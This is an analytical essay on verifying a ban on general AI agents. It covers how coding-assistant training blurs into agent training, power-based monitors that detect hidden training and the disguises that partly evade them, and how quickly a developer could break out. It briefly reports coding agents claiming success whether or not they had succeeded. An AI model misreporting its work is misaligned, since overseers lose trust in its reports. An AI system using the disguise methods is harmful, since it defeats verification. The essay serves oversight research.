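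People remember being recruited, so those who turned down an offer from a covert project may be more useful to a verifier than the former employers of those who accepted. An employer can see who has left, but not always where they went. If one in four people accepted, a project that hired 40 specialists would leave 120 others who owed it no loyalty and knew that an unfamiliar company had been looking for people with experience training agents.

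## Experiments on turning coding assistants into agents

If a verifier gets past the front companies and reaches the computers of a company that sells a coding assistant, she will probably find agentic training there, because AI companies now use it to improve their coding assistants. A tool-only rule might well allow this, since a system that works alone but only on software is narrow. The rule would forbid training a general agent that could also run an office or carry out research. The verifier would have to tell the two kinds of training apart, and published experiments suggest this would be hard.

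### One step of each kind of training

Surge AI, an American company that supplies AI developers with training tasks, has published two training runs that can be compared directly. One taught a model programming and the other taught a model office work, and largely the same researchers did both.

For the coding run, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, started from Kimi K2.7 Code, a model that anyone can download. Most of the 1,700 tasks begin with a prompt asking for a specific change to a real software project. The model works in a sandbox that holds a copy of the project, and its only tool is a command line. It types a command, reads the output and types another, until it decides that it has finished. Hidden tests then check whether the change works, and further tests check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The reward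 is

R = G × (hidden checks passed / all hidden checks),

where G is 1 if everything that used to work still works and 0 if anything has broken. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks an old feature earns nothing.

The model tries each task eight times, and the training software scores each attempt against the others:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R.

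If four attempts earn 0.75 and four earn 0.25, A is +1 for the better attempts and −1 for the worse ones. The software then adjusts the model to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. Each step covers 16 tasks, or 128 attempts, and the whole run took 108 steps.

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta et al., 2026) describes a training run on 363 office tasks. A typical task would be to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which contracts to renew. The model works in a sandbox that holds documents and spreadsheets, and it can use several services in one task, such as a web browser and a calendar. When it stops, a program checks the files it has left against a list of criteria, and meeting 8 of 10 earns a reward of 0.8. A companion paper on the same run, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie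 et al., 2026), reports that weak attempts could also earn a small minimum reward for using the tools and finishing normally.

| | Coding run | Office run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A change to software, or a job on a command line | A piece of office work |
| Sandbox | A software project or a working computer | Files, a browser, office services |
| Tools | Command line only | Several services |
| Automatic check | Hidden tests of the final result | A program that checks the final result |
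| Reward | Share of checks passed, or zero if something broke | Share of criteria met, with a minimum for effort |
| Attempts per task | 8 | 8 |
| Learning algorithm | GSPO | GSPO |
| Part of the model trained | A small add-on (LoRA, rank 32) | The same |
| Chips | 64 Nvidia H200s | 64 Nvidia H200s |

The last four rows are identical. The training software is also closely related, since the office run used an open-source package called slime and the coding run used a package that other developers built from it. *OS-Helix* (2026), which trained an agent to operate a computer by clicking on the screen and writing code, also used slime. Sixty-four H200s are far below the limit of roughly 760 H100s in the new American rule on remote access, so neither run would attract attention by its size.

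Training a coding assistant differs from training an agent for other work in what the prompt asks for, what is in the sandbox and what the check rewards. A verifier can see these differences only by opening the task files, and would learn much less from a log of commands. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that different coding tasks use much the same commands for finding and searching files, and an agent looking for an invoice could use them too.

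Two training runs by one company naturally resemble each other, and a different developer's office training might look less like its coding training. But a company hiding a general agent behind its own coding assistant would, like Surge, have one team and one set of software for both.

### From single answers to an agent

A stricter rule could forbid all agentic training and allow only assistants that answer one request at a time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, tested how far such an assistant is from being an agent. Their team, mostly at the Chinese company Moonshot, trained a model to repair software in a fixed sequence, first naming the file that contains the bug, then writing a fix and a test. The model completes each step in a single answer and never chooses what to do next.

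On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, this model solved 60.4% when it could write 40 fixes and 40 tests for each bug and pick the best fix, and 48.0% with one fix and one test. The researchers then trained it to imitate 5,016 transcripts of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as a coding agent, which another group had already published. Without any reinforcement learning as an agent, the adapted model solved 48.6% in a single attempt while choosing its own actions, about the same as it had solved as a step-by-step tool with one fix and one test.

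They also tried smaller sets of transcripts, and about 100 were enough for the repair model to match the score that its original base model reached only with all 5,016. At 40 exchanges per transcript, 100 transcripts would take about 4,000 exchanges with a stronger model. Five of the fake accounts that Anthropic described could have collected that many on their busiest day. Training on the transcripts would not need a sandbox or automatic tests, because they are just text.

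This result is less striking because the repair model had already trained on agent-like examples. Its early training used about 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some 20 billion of these were synthetic examples of reasoning and agent-like interaction, which the researchers repeated four times, making them more than half of the total. Given 200 transcripts, a version of the model with only this early training adapted about as well as the finished one. Much of the head start may therefore have come from the agent-like examples rather than from practice in single-step repair. A verifier who read the early training data could have found these examples.

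Finding sandboxes would not have helped an inspector distinguish agentic training from single-step training, because the repair model also learned by running its fixes against tests, on a system that could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. A strict rule that allowed single-step training would therefore have to allow most of the equipment for agentic training too.

Kimi-Dev became a coding agent, and the researchers tested it only on software, so their results don't show whether training on software makes a model good at anything else.

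### Transfer to other kinds of work

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 only to repair bugs, one answer at a time. They rewarded the model for how closely its fix matched the text of the human programmer's fix, so the training never ran any code. The model also improved at several other tasks. A second version, trained to imitate worked solutions instead, got worse on average outside bug repair.

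The table sets some of these results beside those from Surge's two runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair, single answers | Predicting what a program will output | 61.9% | 75.5% |
| Bug repair, single answers | Maths problems | 70.9% | 73.7% |
| Bug repair, single answers | General knowledge questions | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Coding, as an agent | Hard command-line jobs in seven fields | 1.4% | 12.1% |
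| Coding, as an agent | Complete software systems, built over hours | 5% | 25% |
| Office work, as an agent | Repairs to real software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Office work, as an agent | Command-line jobs | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The maths scores allow for different ways of writing the answer. Under stricter marking, the gain is more than ten points, but much of that came from the trained model following the required format. None of Wei and colleagues' outside tests involved an agent.

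Surge's coding run is more relevant to the question because some of the command-line tasks involve science, hardware or media, though they still require skill with the command line. The hours-long test has only 20 tasks, and the number solved rose from one to five.

The office run had the most surprising result. Its tasks included no software engineering, although some used a command line, yet the model became better at repairing software. It also ran formal tests in 73% of its repair attempts, up from 38% before the run. Ritchie and colleagues think it had learned general habits, such as keeping track of a goal and checking its own work. They acknowledge that they have only one model and one run and can't show what caused the gain. Surge also sells training tasks, so it benefits if they prove widely useful. A covert project posing as a coding assistant would need coding practice to improve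 office skills, which neither run measured.

Other groups have found that training on one kind of screen-based task can improve an agent's performance on another. In *InfiniteWeb* (2026), an agent trained on artificial websites also got better at using desktop programs, mainly because it gave up less easily and repeated itself less. OS-Helix improved on Windows tasks without any Windows training data. Neither result shows that an agent trained only on code could do the same.

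The clearest negative result comes from Meta. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in one simulated world at a time and tested it in the others. The worlds were an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household and a science laboratory. In early experiments, as the model got better in the world it trained in, it got worse in the others. If large models behave the same way, a project that trained only on coding tasks would risk producing a poor general agent. To avoid that, it would need varied tasks, and the variety would be visible in its task files.

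Liu and colleagues also found that practice on the box puzzle prepared the model better for the laboratory than practice in the household did, although the household tasks look much more like laboratory work. A verifier therefore can't assume that the tasks most like office work are the ones that teach a model to do it. However, the model in the study was hundreds of times smaller than the leading models, and none of the four worlds involved programming.

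Finished coding agents have also had mixed results in business work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by giving them a command line and asking them to run parts of a fictional company through its business software. Claude scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as creating orders and finding the cheapest supplier, but both models did much worse as the tasks combined more constraints. When told to buy only from American suppliers, one agent searched the suppliers' names for words such as "American" and "Northern". The agents nearly always reported success, whether or not they had succeeded. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger. The two models were also trained on far more than code, so their success on the easy tasks doesn't prove that coding practice was the cause.

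The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. On this evidence, software training carries over to the parts of other jobs that a computer can check, but much less to judgement about what the job requires.

### Coding products that became general ones

Several companies have openly widened a coding product into a general one. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a tool for programmers. In September it changed the name of its toolkit for building on Claude Code to the Claude Agent SDK, and explained that its staff were using Claude Code for research, making videos and taking notes. In January 2026 it launched Cowork, which it presented as Claude Code for the rest of a person's work.

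OpenAI introduced its Codex agent for software engineering in May 2025. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said Codex could now do nearly anything professionals do on a computer, and it published scores for desktop use and office work alongside the coding scores.

These are the companies' own advertisements, so they can't be used to tell how far the training changed, but they show how quickly the description of a coding assistant can go out of date. Anthropic offered the technology beneath Claude Code as a general agent toolkit seven months after releasing it, so a regulator who had approved it at release as a programming tool would have been relying on an outdated description. Neither company was hiding anything, since no rule required the product to stay narrow.

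### Marks that could still separate them

| Mark | Access the verifier needs | Innocent explanation she may hear |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | The complete store of training tasks, and records of which ones each run used | Programmers also deal with documents and email |
| Task length | Logs of the actions and time in each attempt | Large software projects take a long time |
| Breadth of tools | Sandbox settings and the list of connected services | The browser is for reading technical manuals |
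| Evaluations run | Results of every internal test, including tests of unreleased models | General tests are a routine safety check |
| Instructions to staff | Guidelines for task writers, contracts with suppliers, project plans, interviews | Varied tasks make the assistant more reliable |

Every one of these explanations is sometimes true, so the marks differ mainly in how well a verifier can check them.

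Task length is the weakest sign of forbidden training. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained general assistants on tasks that averaged between 5 and 14 actions. Successful attempts in Surge's office run took 30 to 40 actions, and its coding agent used a median of 98 steps on one of the harder software tests. A rule against long tasks would therefore mostly catch permitted training.

The list of tools is a slightly better clue, because a coding assistant has no obvious need for a calendar or a payroll system. But a command line can reach almost any program that accepts instructions from other software. Ivanov and colleagues gave their agents only a command line, and *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) argues that this is enough for many business tasks. A company could therefore train a model for office work with a list of tools that looks entirely technical, so the verifier would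 also have to check which programs were running inside the sandbox.

The mix of training tasks is probably the strongest sign of covert agent development, since it determines what the model learns to do. A verifier could estimate the mix from a sample. If 40 of 100 randomly chosen tasks have nothing to do with software, the true share is very likely between 30% and 50%. Any honest company would have some such tasks, so the rule would need to set a limit on their share. A company could also keep a second, undeclared set of tasks. To detect this, the verifier would compare the declared tasks with the computing used. Surge trained on 1,700 coding tasks with 64 chips, and a company that claimed a similar programme but used 1,000 chips would have to explain the difference.

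A developer has to test a general agent to know whether it works, so internal evaluations are useful evidence. Their existence proves little, as OpenAI's published scores show, but missing records would be suspicious if the company had spent heavily on a model. The verifier can also run her own tests if the company gives her the model from before and after training. Surge's office run raised the score on new office tasks from 10.0% to 27.5%, three times its gain on software repair. A model that improved much more on office work than on code would be hard to explain as the result of coding practice. This is a rough guide, because the office test had only 40 tasks and nobody gave it to the coding-trained model.

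Instructions to outside suppliers are better evidence than instructions to staff, which are the easiest to phrase harmlessly, and engineers may sincerely believe the cover story. A firm that writes tasks for a developer keeps its own copies of the orders, drafts and invoices, which the developer can't quietly change. Surge asked its office task writers for realistic work that strong models often failed at, and monitored the collection for variety. A similar order covering many professions would be hard to reconcile with a claim to be building a coding assistant. The verifier would need legal power over the suppliers as well as the developer, and some suppliers would be abroad.

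### A line at autonomy or deployment

Perhaps a rule should regulate a coding model's harness and leave its training alone. The harness is the software that determines the model's tools, its instructions and how long it keeps going, and it heavily affects what the model can do in practice. Mehta and colleagues ran the same coding model in three different harnesses. A government could permit any coding-related training but, for example, require a person to approve each important action or limit how long a system may run unattended. This fits Aguirre's test of meaningful human control.

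Such a rule would be much easier to apply to products. An inspector could buy the coding assistant, give it an office task and see whether it stops to ask for permission. She wouldn't have to decide whether a training task about spreadsheets was really about programming, and fewer honest companies would face accusations over their training data.

It would do less against a covert project, which has no customers. A harness is also simple to build or replace. The one Ivanov and colleagues wrote for business software had a single tool, and the one in Surge's coding run was similarly small. A company that had lawfully trained a strong coding agent would already have done the expensive part and could remove the limits in private, which would make a rapid breakout easier.

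To apply the rule inside a company, a verifier would need records of how the company's staff use its models. These would show how many actions a system took between human instructions, which is a more direct measure of autonomy than anything in the training files. The verifier could compare that number with a fixed limit without judging anyone's purpose. But a company with its own agents would also run them unattended during development and testing. The rule would have to exempt some of that work, and the company could then describe a covert project as a test.

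## Tests that detect disguised training from power use

Task files and test records help a verifier only if the company hands over honest ones. Electricity use is harder to falsify because the verifier can put her own meter on the supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes such sensors among its six ways of checking compliance because inspectors could add them to existing data centres, but it warns of unsolved technical problems. Several studies from 2026 have begun to work on these problems. They mostly address whether chips are training a model or serving one (answering users' requests), which is a narrower question than a tool-only rule would raise.

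### Why training has a rhythm

To train a large model, a developer usually splits each batch of text among many chips. Each chip calculates how the model should change to better predict that chip's share of the text. The chips then exchange results, and all wait for the slowest before starting the next batch. They draw more power while calculating than while communicating, and they switch between the two at the same time, so the load of the whole data centre rises and falls about once a second.

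*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that calculation fills 55 to 80% of each training cycle, and that power drops by about 30% while the chips exchange data. These swings are large enough to worry grid engineers. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates that the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips could swing by up to 67 megawatts.

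Serving has no such cycle. Requests arrive at irregular times, and a server starts new ones as others finish. Reading a prompt takes more power than writing the answer, so the load varies, but not at a fixed interval. Variations across separate servers also partly cancel out, so a hundred independent servers fluctuate only about ten times as much as one, while a hundred synchronised chips fluctuate a hundred times as much as one chip. Measurements in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) showed a regular power pattern during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, but no large periodic drops during steady serving.

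### Measurements on single chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier sorted the traces into training, serving and non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data.

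The classifier mainly detected when the chip updated the model's weights, a step limited by how fast memory can move data, which makes it draw power differently from the other calculations. It didn't rely on the once-a-second rhythm, because a single chip has no other chips to exchange results with.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as serving. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small updates to part of the model into ordinary text generation, and the classifier caught 48 to 88% of those traces, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, so an operator would need roughly 40 to 225% more chip time to do the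 same work.

The second study, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), needs no probe because it reads nine counters built into Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Its data came from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and did nearly as well on kinds of chip that were missing from its training data.

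The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. It learned to catch every disguise it had examples of. In the last round, they could study the classifier's inner workings when designing disguises, and detection of disguises the classifier hadn't seen fell to between 43% and 87%. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging, since a serious project would need many chips.

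Two weaknesses matter more than the accuracy figure. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of innocent work, so in a data centre with 10,000 chips serving customers it would flag about 300 at any time. The operator also controls the software that reports the counter readings and could send false values. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on chips having tamper-resistant counters and signed readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids this problem, but somebody would have to install one on every chip or a sample of them.

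### A meter for the whole data centre

Kimpson and colleagues studied a single meter on a site's power supply. They had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility, so they simulated power traces for sites that were mainly training or mainly serving, each with a few smaller training jobs in the background.

The study uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that can follow a rhythm in power use as its frequency changes. Real training speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, and a test that looks for a swing at one fixed frequency fails when the rhythm drifts.

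The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. For each frequency it calculates

L = ln(strength at that frequency / median strength in the frame).

A typical frequency has an L of about 0, and one seven times as strong as the median has an L of about 2. The program then considers every possible path that picks one frequency per frame, and scores each path as

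V = (sum of L along the path − number of steps the frequency moves) / number of frames.

The highest V is the result for those five minutes. As an invented example, suppose there are three frames, each with an L of 2. A training rhythm that shifts by one step once scores (6 − 1) / 3, or about 1.7. Random peaks that jump five steps from each frame to the next score (6 − 10) / 3, or about −1.3.

Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that only 1% of simulated serving traces exceeded it. At that setting the tracker caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal. That gives a likelihood ratio of at least 96 from five minutes of data. The 1% is approximate because it is based on only 200 serving traces, two of which exceeded the threshold. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. At one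 reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

### The price of hiding

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in all. The tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of them. Only one kind hid most windows, by making the amount of calculation in each cycle highly irregular. The chips stay busy, but the model learns less from each batch of text, so the operator needs more computing to reach the same result. The team measured this extra computing by training a small model on one chip.

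| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computing needed | 267% | 93% |

A violator would choose the second version because it hides more and has lower overhead, so its 93% overhead is the more relevant figure. Tuning the training settings for the disguise reduced that overhead to 81%.

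The whole-day test combines weak evidence from 288 five-minute windows. An innocent site would set off about three false alarms in a day, while a training run that hides 73% of its windows would set off about 78 alarms. The researchers' method of combining the windows flagged only about 0.1% of innocent sites over the day.

Some runs escaped because the disguise worked much better at certain natural rhythms. A few of them triggered alarms in at most 2% of windows, which made them hard to distinguish from an innocent site. About one run in eight would have escaped this test however long the verifier watched. The simulation assigned rhythms at random, but an operator who knew the test and could choose the rhythm might escape more often, so the 87% detection rate is probably too optimistic against a careful violator.

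Even so, the figure compares well with the inspection game described earlier, where a violator who stood to gain 10 had to face a 53% chance of detection. Doubling the computing would also burden a large project heavily. A run that needed 10,000 chips for three months would need more than 19,000 chips, or nearly six months on the same 10,000. A 64-chip run, like those Surge AI published, would need about 60 more chips, which many companies could spare.

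### Innocent rhythms and untested sites

An alarm shows that something is drawing power in a regular cycle, but activities other than training can also do this. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained nothing, including a non-AI calculation with a similar cycle and user requests arriving at regular intervals. Three classifiers that had perfectly separated training from serving labelled at least 97% of these traces as training. The team also found that power management on a real A100 chip produced a slow oscillation within the range the tracker searches.

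These loads could greatly reduce the value of an alarm. If a hypothetical 5% of innocent sites ran something with a training-like rhythm, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 6% and the likelihood ratio would fall from 96 to about 16. A verifier could list each site's known rhythms and ignore them, but an operator who knew the list could adjust the training to match one.

The tracker also assumes that training is synchronous and that its rhythm falls within the tracker's range. The slowest cycle it looks for lasts about three seconds, but the *Pre-Dispatch* paper reports measured power swings with cycles as long as tens of seconds. A verifier could extend the range by using longer frames. Large batteries between the chips and the meter, which a site might install for the grid's benefit, could also smooth out the load. The verifier could then meter the batteries, which would have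 to charge and discharge in time with the training.

The serving half of the simulation is the least certain part, because the researchers built it from published descriptions of how servers schedule work and did not check it against measured traces. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) finds that a serving site's demand depends on how many of its chips happen to change state at the same time, so real serving could be more rhythmic than it is in the simulation.

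### Checking work against a declaration

Another approach is to ask operators to declare what their chips do, then look for any other activity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 while it served a small model or sat idle, and fitted a detector to only those recordings, which included no training. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, typically within three seconds.

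The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. It was serving for under half an hour, so the true false-alarm rate during serving could be as high as six an hour. The detector's alarm threshold is also set from recordings that must not include hidden training. When Kimpson made training about 5% of those recordings, the detector stopped catching the best-hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would have to watch the chip while recording it, and later run some training herself to check that the alarm still worked.

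Measuring a site's total electricity use is a much weaker check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured A100 chips and calculated how much computing could be hidden within a given energy total. In the worst case, the hidden computing could reach 116% of the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use lower-precision numbers, which the chip processes faster. If the verifier could rerun the declared work and measure its energy, the limit fell to about 6% in the best case.

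### Reinforcement learning and agents

All of these detection studies concentrated on ordinary training. Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model spends most of its time generating attempts. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the larger reasoning model, text generation used 87% of the energy in the final training stages specific to that version, and they describe this work as functionally identical to large-scale serving. The generating chips drew about 600 watts each, while the chips that updated the model drew 130 to 220 watts because they were idle about three quarters of the time. Power readings for the whole site would therefore mostly resemble serving.

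Power use in reinforcement learning can also follow a slower cycle. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, measured different power use in the two phases on 32 H100 chips that alternated between generating responses and training. The cycle's length depends on the length of the responses, which changes as the model learns. Olmo 3's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so a cycle would probably last minutes, far too long for the tracker. Developers can also run the two jobs at once on separate chips, which would blur the cycle. Agents add irregular pauses while they wait for tests and other programs to finish.

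A probe on one of the updating chips might still detect the updates, as Gargiulo and Kulp's did, but none of these studies tested this on reinforcement learning. A violator might therefore not need to disguise agentic training, and would avoid the 93% penalty.

The verifier could instead ask who received the text. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of generated attempts, or nearly 2 million responses. A company that claimed such a workload came from serving customers should be able to show requests and payments for a similar amount of text.

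Power use can't separate agent training from coding-assistant training either, because it depends on the arithmetic the chips perform, not on whether the task involves a bug or a spreadsheet. If a company lawfully trains a coding assistant, a verifier would learn from an alarm only what the company already admits. These tests would be most useful at a site that declares no training, such as the hospital that says its chips only read scans, and even there they would mainly detect ordinary training.

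## Latency and the time needed for a rapid breakout

A developer that can wait does not have to disguise its training. It could obey a tool-only rule for years, keep its chips and staff busy with a lawful coding assistant, and train a general agent only once it judged that the gain outweighed the punishment. Arms-control specialists use "latency" for the lawful means to build something banned quickly, and "breakout" for the dash to build it. An inspector who visits before the breakout finds no violation, and the developer has nothing to hide except an intention to break the rule, which it may not have formed yet.

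### States that could build a bomb

Enriching uranium makes reactor fuel, and reprocessing spent fuel recovers plutonium for reuse. Either can also supply the material for a bomb. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach looked for every enrichment and reprocessing plant built between 1939 and 2012 and found them in about 30 countries, most of which never built a bomb. Japan owns about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium and holds roughly 9 tonnes of it in Japan, enough for more than a thousand bombs at the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kilograms each.

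Whether this capability helps a state is less clear. In *Influence without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann finds that latency can deter attackers and bring influence, but it also provokes conflict and arms races. The outcome depends largely on whether other governments believe the state will stop short of a bomb. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) describes a related trade-off for states that want concessions. Such a state has the most leverage when it has enough nuclear technology to credibly threaten to build a bomb, but not so much that it can't credibly promise not to.

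Both accounts rest on few cases, and states often seek latency because they are already in danger, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Still, the contrast between Iran and Japan fits both accounts. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, while no government talks of bombing Japan's. An AI developer that could build a general agent within days would be at the far end of Volpe's range, where a promise not to build one would not reassure anyone.

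North Korea made its dash for a nuclear weapon openly. In December 2002 it expelled the IAEA inspectors who were monitoring about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The next month it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then reprocessed the rods and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years' warning but did not prevent the test.

### The one-year target for Iran

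The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers tried to make a breakout slow enough for others to respond. American officials wanted Iran to need at least a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The calculation is a division:

breakout time = separative work needed / (number of centrifuges × separative work per centrifuge per year).

Separative work measures the effort of separating uranium's two main isotopes. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. The agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. Each could do about 0.9 units of separative work a year, for a total of roughly 4,550.

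| Starting material | Units needed for one bomb's worth | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 | 14 months |
| Natural uranium plus the small stock the agreement allowed | 4,400 | 12 months |
| A large stock enriched to 3.67% | 1,500 | 4 months |
| A stock enriched to 60% | 60 | 5 days |

These figures assume the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 when the plant starts from natural uranium, 0.7% when it starts from the 3.67% stock, and 20% when it starts from the 60% stock. Before the agreement, Iran was running about 10,200 centrifuges and had a large stock of low-enriched uranium, for which the same method gives a breakout time of about two months. American officials estimated two to three months at the time.

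The limits left little room for a civilian industry. In 2014 Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said the country would eventually need 190,000 units a year to fuel power reactors, about 40 times what the agreement allowed. But a plant of that size could enrich enough uranium for 35 bombs a year, so negotiators could not have accepted it and kept the one-year margin.

After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran rebuilt its stocks, and by June 2025 it held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. As the last row of the table shows, Iran had already done about 99% of the separative work needed to make a bomb from that material. None of these times includes making the bomb itself, which would probably take months more, although a state could prepare for much of that work in small laboratories that are hard to find.

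### The same calculation for agents

A developer that lawfully holds a strong base model is in a similar position to a state with highly enriched uranium, because it did most of the computing earlier and with permission. The time it would need to produce a general agent is roughly

T = P + N / (n × s × u),

where P is the preparation and testing time, N the number of training operations, n the number of chips, s the speed of one chip and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice.

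No one has published the number of operations a general agent needs, so the example here uses a proposed legal limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would forbid more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model. It rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10¹⁵. With 10,000 H100s running at 40% of that speed, the training would take

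10²³ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds,

or about seven hours. The table gives the times for other clusters and for two larger runs. The draft treaty would ban any new training above 10²⁴ operations, and the American bill described earlier would pause work on systems that took 10²⁵ or more.

| Chips (H100s at 40%) | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, the most the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
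| 760, about the limit in the American rule on remote access | 4 days | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

MIRI argues that its cap on unmonitored chips would make an illegally large run "infeasibly slow". That is right for training a new model but doubtful for further training of an existing one, since a patient violator could wait six months. MIRI also estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. After two more years of that progress, 16 chips could get the same result as those six months of training in about three weeks, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

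A real breakout could take more or less than seven hours. MIRI describes its thresholds as best guesses, and they are not measurements of how much computation it takes to train an agent. Surge AI's 64 H200s, which do this kind of arithmetic about as fast as H100s, would take 45 days to reach the limit, so useful agentic training may need far fewer operations. But 40% utilization is generous for reinforcement learning, which leaves many chips waiting. At 10%, the run would take 28 hours.

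Some steps also have to happen in order. Surge's coding run took 108 steps, each starting from the model the previous step produced. If, hypothetically, the slowest attempt in every step took an hour, the run would take at least four and a half days, no matter how many chips were used. Developers can overlap the steps to save some of that time.

Preparation may take longer than all of this. A company with a coding assistant already has sandboxes, training software and experienced staff, and some of what a model learns from code carries over to other work, but the company would probably lack a varied set of tasks. Suppose it needs 90 days to commission and check them, five days to train and 30 days to test the result. The breakout takes about four months, and doubling the number of chips saves a few hours at most. If the company had already collected the tasks for some lawful purpose, the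 time would fall to five weeks, and an inspector who counted only chips would miss the difference.

### The dispute over stockpiled computing

Researchers have debated this problem mostly in connection with plans to slow AI development. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree around 2030 to hold back improvements in AI software and inspect each other's data centres, while the world's stock of chips keeps growing.

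Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this growth in computing is dangerous. Computing would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, a year-long explosion might therefore take two weeks instead, and after a collapse in 2040 it might take less than a day. Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement forbade them to use, and a violator could start using them at once.

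The AI Futures Project knew of this objection and had reasons for accepting the risk. More chips let developers run larger models that reason in readable text, which should be easier to check than smaller models with hidden reasoning. Algorithms also leak to covert projects much more easily than chips do, so a violator with a few smuggled chips would fall further behind as lawful computing grew. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group also rejects a complete halt because it expects such an agreement to be unstable.

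The plan's main safeguard is a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and its chips would need regular permission messages from the other side. Davidson doubts that anyone could detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days, and doubts even more that a government would choose to. If the violator were American, China would lose its own data centres by retaliating, and the violator might already have copied its models elsewhere. He suggests pausing chip production first and letting software improve slowly, because adding chips later is easier than persuading countries to destroy them. But he is unsure which approach is safer, and he supports much of the plan.

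A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that computing isn't the only input to research. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips don't make it shorter. The 108 training steps impose the same limit, which makes Davidson's shortest times look too short. But a process that takes a few weeks would still be faster than most governments could agree on a response.

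A tool-only rule would create a similar stockpile without anyone planning it. If coding assistants are popular, their developers will lawfully buy more chips every year and will need less and less time to train an agent.

### What the remedies would cost

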